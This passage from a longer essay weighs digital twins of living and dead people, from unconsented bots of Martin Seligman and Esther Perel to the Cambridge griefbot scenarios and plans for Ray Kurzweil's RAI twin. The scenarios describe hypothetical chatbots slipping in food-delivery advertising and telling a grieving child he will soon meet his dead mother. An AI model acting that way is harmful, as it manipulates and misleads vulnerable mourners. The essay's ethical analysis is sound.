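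### Twins made without consent

The psychologist Martin Seligman, a founder of positive psychology, learned about his digital twin from an email. Politico reported in December 2023 that a former student, Yukun Zhao, and a team in China had spent two months building the chatbot, called "Ask Martin", from Seligman's writings without asking him. Seligman, who was in his eighties and thinking about what would become of his work, was impressed and shared the bot with family and friends. His wife was "blown away by it".

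Martin Seligman approved Ask Martin only after it was built, when refusing would have been difficult. The chatbot composed new sentences, so it didn't necessarily copy his. He could have complained that the team had copied his books to build it, but US courts were only beginning to consider such cases. In June 2025 one federal judge ruled that training a language model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Seligman, who was in Pennsylvania, would also have found it hard to sue a team in Beijing.

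Politico described a second case, in which a technology entrepreneur, Alex Furmansky, built a chatbot of the psychotherapist Esther Perel from her podcasts and used it to get over a break-up. Furmansky and Zhao both had sympathetic reasons, but a therapist's twin may give bad advice to someone in distress, who will reasonably associate that advice with the therapist. Lester set limits for his twin beforehand, but Seligman and Perel had no chance to do so.

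A dead person can't object to being imitated or come to accept it. In October 2024, Drew Crecente found that a user of Character.AI, a service for making chatbots, had created one with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, who had been murdered in 2006. The company removed it after the family complained. The bot was presented as a cheerful expert on video games and resembled Jennifer only in name and face. The harm therefore had little to do with how accurately it imitated her, though a more accurate imitation might have been worse.

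Unofficial copies will become more common because they are cheap, as the $81 imitations of novelists suggest. With an official twin, readers can at least check an unofficial copy's answers, which is a decent argument for making RAI.

### Replicas of the dead

Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska describe three invented scenarios in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024). In the first, a woman makes a free chatbot of her grandmother, who had never consented. When the trial of the premium service ends, the chatbot starts recommending a food delivery company. In the second, a dying mother leaves a chatbot of herself for her eight-year-old son, and it begins to talk as though the two of them will soon meet in person.

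In the third, an elderly man secretly buys a 20-year subscription to a chatbot of himself for his adult children. After he dies, one of them ignores the chatbot and gets a stream of messages from it. The other talks to it, finds it exhausting and feels guilty about wanting to stop. They can't have it switched off, because the contract is between their father and the company.

The researchers want consent from both the person whose data the company uses and the people who will talk to the chatbot. They also recommend restricting the services to adults and having procedures for retiring a chatbot with dignity, such as a digital funeral. Their scenarios illustrate what could go wrong but can't show how often it does. The third scenario is the most relevant to RAI, because Kurzweil has agreed to his twin but his children and grandchildren may not all want to hear it interviewed in his voice for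 decades.

There is some evidence that replicas help mourners. Anna Xygkou and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten mourners who had used chatbots, in some cases to imitate the person who had died. They mostly described the experience as helpful, for example because they could say things they had left unsaid. But people who choose to try a chatbot and then talk about it are likely to be more enthusiastic than mourners in general, and the interviews can't rule out that some people get stuck in their grief.

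Replicas can also let people get to know a relative they never met, as Fredbot did in a limited way for Amy Kurzweil. Most admirers of a public thinker aren't bereaved, and a good twin could give them a lively way into a large body of work. Forbidding a twin that the author wants seems presumptuous. Most of the dangers in the Cambridge scenarios have ordinary remedies, such as a ban on advertising and an easy way to cancel.

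The objection that the replica attributes to a dead person words they never said is harder to answer. Christopher Pelkey was shot dead in a road-rage incident in Arizona. At his killer's sentencing in May 2025, his family showed the court an AI video of him expressing forgiveness. Pelkey's sister had written the script. She said that she was not ready to forgive the man herself but believed her brother would have been. The judge praised the video and thought the forgiveness was genuine. The sister may have been right about her brother, but a letter in her own name would have made it clearer that the court was hearing her judgement.

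*Generative Ghosts* (2025), by Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker, distinguishes replicas that speak as a dead person from those that speak about them, and replicas that stay as they were when the person died from those that keep changing. RAI already speaks partly as Kurzweil, and its makers plan to keep updating it. Continuing both after his death would let other people decide what opinions to attribute to him about events he didn't live to see.

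Suppose Kurzweil has died by 2033, life expectancy has barely moved, and somebody asks RAI about his forecast for 2032. An updated twin could admit the mistake or call the forecast slightly late. Kurzweil Technologies promotes his ideas, so it would have an interest in the second answer. A twin frozen at his death could only repeat the forecast, and would become less useful over time.

Answering in the third person would avoid most of these problems, though it would be less exciting than a conversation with Ray Kurzweil and probably harder to sell. The software could report what Kurzweil predicted and when, give the latest figures, and let the user judge. It could use his voice only for passages he wrote or spoke.

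Kurzweil can still decide for himself what happens to RAI after his death. He could require in the venture's contracts that RAI stop using "I" for new opinions when he dies, and name someone with no share of the income who may retire it. He could also set a date on which RAI shuts down unless that person renews it, so that nobody in his family has to switch it off.
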